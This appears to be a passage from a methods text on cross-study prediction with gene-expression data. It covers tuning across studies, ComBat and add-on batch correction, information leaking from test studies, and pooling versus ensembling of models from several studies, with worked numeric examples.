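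Schüller, Boulesteix and colleagues (2019), in *Improved outcome prediction across data sources through robust parameter tuning*, tested alternatives on 15 gene-activity data sets from one type of microarray. The task was to predict a person's sex, which every data set records in the same way. The researchers used a random 2,500 of the 54,675 measurements, because the full set would have made the task too easy. For each of the 210 ordered pairs of data sets A and B, they trained on A, used B only for tuning where a method needed it, and calculated the AUC on the other 13 combined. They compared five ways to choose a setting:

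- Internal tuning takes the setting with the best five-fold cross-validation score in A.
- External tuning trains on A with every setting and takes the one that scores best on B.
- The one-standard-error rule takes the simplest model whose cross-validated AUC in A is within about one standard error of the best.
- The fixed-factor rule takes the simplest model whose error, 1 − AUC, is below 1.5 times the lowest error in A.
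- The tuned-factor rule tries factors of 1, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 2 and takes the one that works best on B.

For example, if the best cross-validated AUC in A is 0.90, the lowest error is 0.10. A factor of 1.5 allows an error of up to 0.15, so the rule selects the simplest model with an AUC above 0.85. A cap on the error, usually 0.4, rules out nearly useless models.

External tuning clearly beat internal tuning for the lasso and for one version of boosting, and made no real difference for ridge regression, support vector machines and random forests. The one-standard-error and fixed-factor rules did as well as external tuning or better for algorithms that transferred well, but worse for the three that transferred badly, whose models became too simple. The tuned-factor rule did at least as well as external tuning for every algorithm except ridge, where it was very slightly worse. It nearly always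 chose the largest factor, 2, where simpler models helped, so a larger factor might have been better.

These results support stronger regularisation for only some algorithms. For the lasso, external tuning chose slightly weaker penalties than internal tuning, so its advantage there must come from something else, perhaps from less variation in its choices. When internal and external tuning had equal amounts of data, their AUCs hardly differed.

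Schüller and colleagues also tested using B both to choose the setting and to compute the final score. The AUC on B was much higher than on the 13 other data sets. Choosing the setting on four fifths of B and scoring on the remaining fifth barely reduced the difference, so it did not come mainly from picking a setting that scored highest by luck. They conclude that the chosen settings suited B better than other data.

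Part of the difference may come from how they calculated the AUC. The AUC on B compares patients from one laboratory, while the AUC on the 13 others compares patients across laboratories. If the blood marker from the previous section has an AUC of 0.76 in each of two equally large studies, but one instrument reads 3 units higher, the AUC for the two combined is 0.65. Averaging 13 separate AUCs would have avoided this.

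Schüller and colleagues suggest that a researcher with only two studies, A and B, tune within A, test on B, and report that score. The researcher may then use B to improve the settings of the model for release, and the reported score will probably be slightly too low for that model. With more studies, the inner loop of the nested design tunes the settings on held-out studies, and every study still contributes to training.

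### What a batch correction takes from the test study

ComBat, a common batch correction, assumes that each batch shifts and stretches the readings of each gene. In its simplest form, it replaces a reading x from batch b with

x′ = m + s × (x − m_b) / s_b,

where m_b and s_b are the gene's mean and standard deviation in the batch, and m and s are the values it should have. If a batch has readings of 10, 12 and 14, and the target has mean 5 and standard deviation 1, the corrected readings are 4, 5 and 6. The full method also borrows information across genes to steady the estimates from small batches.

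Some corrections also use the outcomes, so that they don't remove real differences between ill and healthy people. If a correction uses the test study's outcomes, information about them leaks into the test. For example, the blood marker has a mean of 0.5 in its training study, where half the people are ill. At the test hospital, 20% are ill and the instrument reads 1 too high, which gives a mean of 1.2. A correction without outcomes subtracts 0.7, which leaves every reading 0.3 too high, and the model flags 42% of healthy people at the old cut-off of 0.5. A correction that uses the outcomes subtracts the full 1, and the model flags 31%. A new hospital that doesn't yet know its patients' outcomes could only use the first correction, so it would flag 42%.

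A correction can also use the test study's inputs without its outcomes. Gao and colleagues used the test study as the reference for ComBat, adjusting each training study to resemble it before training the models. Zhang developed this reference-batch version of ComBat in the dissertation mentioned earlier. In Gao and colleagues' simulation of different populations, the AUC of a model trained on one study rose from about 0.56 to 0.66, 0.88 or 0.96, depending on the strength of the disease's effect. In the six real colorectal-cancer studies, the average AUC of single-study models rose only from 0.63 to 0.65.

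When a batch correction uses unlabelled measurements from the test study, the resulting scores are valid for a hospital that can send such measurements before the developer trains its model. They don't apply to a model that has to be ready before those measurements arrive. They may also be slightly too high for later patients, because the correction used the same patients as the test. The researcher can check this by calculating the correction from half of the test study and scoring the model on the other half.

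An add-on correction adjusts only the new patients' readings towards the training data, leaving the training data and the model unchanged. It can use the same formula, with m and s from the training study, but it still needs a group of patients to estimate m_b and s_b. If the group is a single patient, that patient's reading is the batch mean, so the correction would set every gene to the training average, and every patient corrected alone would get the same prediction. Parker, Bravo and Leek (2014) point out in *Removing batch effects for prediction problems with frozen surrogate variable analysis* that most corrections were designed for whole populations, while clinics analyse samples one at a time.

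Add-on quantile normalisation can be applied to a single new patient. It sorts each training patient's readings, then averages the lowest readings across patients, the second lowest, and so on. It replaces each of the new patient's readings with the average for its rank. With three genes and averages of 2, 5 and 9, a new patient with readings of 10, 30 and 20 gets 2, 9 and 5. This removes any distortion that keeps the patient's readings in the same order, but not one that shifts a single gene enough to change the order.

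| Correction | What it uses from the new study | Model fixed in advance? | One patient at a time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on all studies with outcomes | Inputs and outcomes | No | No |
| Test study as the reference | Inputs | No | No |
| Add-on batch correction | Inputs of a group of patients | Yes | No |
| Add-on normalisation | Inputs of the patient | Yes | Yes |

A clinic could also estimate the shift from its first 50 patients and then apply it to each later patient. The estimate would have a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations, and the clinic would have to estimate the shift again after changing its equipment. To test this plan, the researcher would estimate the shift from 50 patients in each held-out study, apply it to the remaining patients, and score the model on them.

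### How well add-on correction works

Hornung, Causeur and colleagues (2016), in *Improving cross-study prediction through addon batch effect adjustment and addon normalization*, applied the leave-one-in design to 34 microarray data sets, again with sex as the outcome. They compared seven correction methods, one of them in two versions, against no correction. With two kinds of normalisation, seven classifiers, two training sizes and three test sizes, this made 756 settings. They scored predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. For each training set, they calculated one coefficient from the total correct and incorrect classifications over the 33 test sets.

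Add-on normalisation improved the scores in many settings and lowered them in none. Batch correction helped four of the seven classifiers and was usually more effective than normalisation where it helped. Using both was no better than batch correction alone. ComBat, subtracting each study's mean, and two methods based on ratios did about equally well. Frozen surrogate variable analysis, which Parker and colleagues proposed, and FAbatch never helped and often did harm. Frozen surrogate variable analysis assumes that the training and test data are similar, which is seldom true of different studies.

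The correction worked about as well with a test group of 20 patients as with up to 70, but with five it often made predictions slightly worse. The mean of five readings has a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for 20 readings, so in a group that small the correction can add more error than it removes.

Boosting did not benefit because it was already almost perfect without correction. ComBat badly hurt random forests with five training sets in which one sex was much more common than the other. The forests then assigned almost all test patients to the more common sex, because ComBat had treated a difference in the share of men and women as a batch effect. The same problem affects the blood marker in the clinic where 1% of people are ill. Matching its mean to that of the training study raises every reading by 0.49, and the model then flags 50% of healthy people instead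 of 31%, although the instrument was working correctly.

The Matthews coefficient depends on the cut-off, so a new cut-off alone might have given part of the benefit of correction. A second matrix of AUCs would show whether correction also improves the ranking of patients.

### Pooling the studies or combining their models

A developer with several training studies can pool them and train one model, or train one model on each study and combine the predictions. Patil and Parmigiani proposed the second approach for multi-study data in 2018. As *Tree-Weighting for Multi-Study Ensemble Learners* defines it, the combined prediction for a patient with measurements x is

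Ŷ(x) = w₁Ŷ₁(x) + … + w_KŶ_K(x),

where Ŷ_k is the model from study k and w_k is its weight. The weights can be equal, proportional to the size of each study, or based on how well each model predicts the other studies. Gao and colleagues use a version of the last rule that subtracts each model's loss from the highest loss. With losses of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.70, the differences are 0.10, 0.08 and 0, so the weights are 0.56, 0.44 and 0. Stacking, which Parmigiani (2022) presents as a way to train a generalist, applies every model to every training study and finds the weights by regressing the outcomes on the predictions.

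Pooling averages out more of the random error, because one model learns from all the patients. Combining gives more protection against a study with unusual effects. Guan, Parmigiani and Patil (2019), in *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Prediction*, proved for linear models that there is a transition point. Pooling has the lower prediction error if the predictors' effects vary little between studies, and combining has the lower error if they vary more. For one normally distributed predictor and many studies of n patients, combining with equal weights wins if the variance of the effect between studies is above

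σ_ε² / ((n − 2)v),

where σ_ε² is the variance of the outcome that the predictor leaves unexplained and v is the variance of the predictor. If both are 1, the effect has to vary with a standard deviation of more than 0.14 when each study has 50 patients, but only 0.045 when each has 500. Large studies can already produce precise models by themselves, so they gain less from pooling. The rule can change when there are more predictors than patients in each study. For ridge regression with enough such studies, Guan and colleagues expect pooling to win however much the effects vary.

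Shyr, Sur and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Study Boosting*, derived a similar transition point for boosting with linear models. In simulations by Guan and colleagues, combining separate random forests always beat pooling in some settings. In the other settings, it overtook pooling much earlier than it did with other algorithms.

Researchers can estimate the transition point without spoiling the test if they use only the training studies. Guan and colleagues did this when predicting women's cholesterol from gut bacteria. When they divided one study into five parts, the effects had an estimated standard deviation of 0.005, below the thresholds of 0.27 for least squares and 0.05 for ridge regression. Pooling four parts then gave lower errors on the fifth than combining separately trained models, for all five algorithms. When they trained on a Chinese and a European study and tested on a third,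 the estimate was 18.3, above the thresholds of 15.2 and 4.4. Combining was better for least squares, ridge regression and a neural network, about equal for random forests and worse for the lasso. The third study had only 32 women, and an estimate of variation from two studies is very uncertain. Guan and colleagues warn that such estimates may be imprecise with ten studies or fewer.

Results on other real data are also mixed. In Gao and colleagues' leave-one-study-out tests on colorectal cancer, pooling studies and combining models both raised AUC by roughly 0.1 over single-study models, and no way of combining models beat pooling. On tuberculosis, combining models did slightly better than pooling, with or without ComBat. They also cite *Robustifying genomic classifiers to batch effects via ensemble learning*, by Zhang, Johnson and Parmigiani, as evidence that combining models works better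 than ComBat when batch differences are large.

The weights can also leak information. Two of the seven weighting rules that Gao and colleagues tested use outcomes from the test study. One calculates the weights from half of the test patients. The other weights the models' predictions for each patient by how well the models rank the remaining test patients. The scores for these two rules apply to a hospital that already has patients with known outcomes, so comparing them with the scores for simple pooling is unfair.

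The leave-one-in matrix makes it easy to calculate the weights without using the held-out study. When F is the outer study, the researcher deletes F's row and column and calculates the weights from the other five studies. To score the combined model on an inner study, the researcher deletes that study's row and column as well. The researcher can reuse the same six single-study models for each setting in every fold, whereas testing pooling takes 21 models for each setting.

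The choice between pooling and combining belongs in the inner loop, like any other setting. With six studies, that choice is based on only five inner scores in each outer fold. If combining beats pooling by 0.02, −0.01, 0.03, 0.00 and 0.01, its average lead is 0.01 with a standard error of about 0.007, or somewhat more because the training sets overlap. When the lead is this uncertain, the researcher can choose one approach in advance for other reasons, such as a single model being easier to maintain, and report the outer scores of both.
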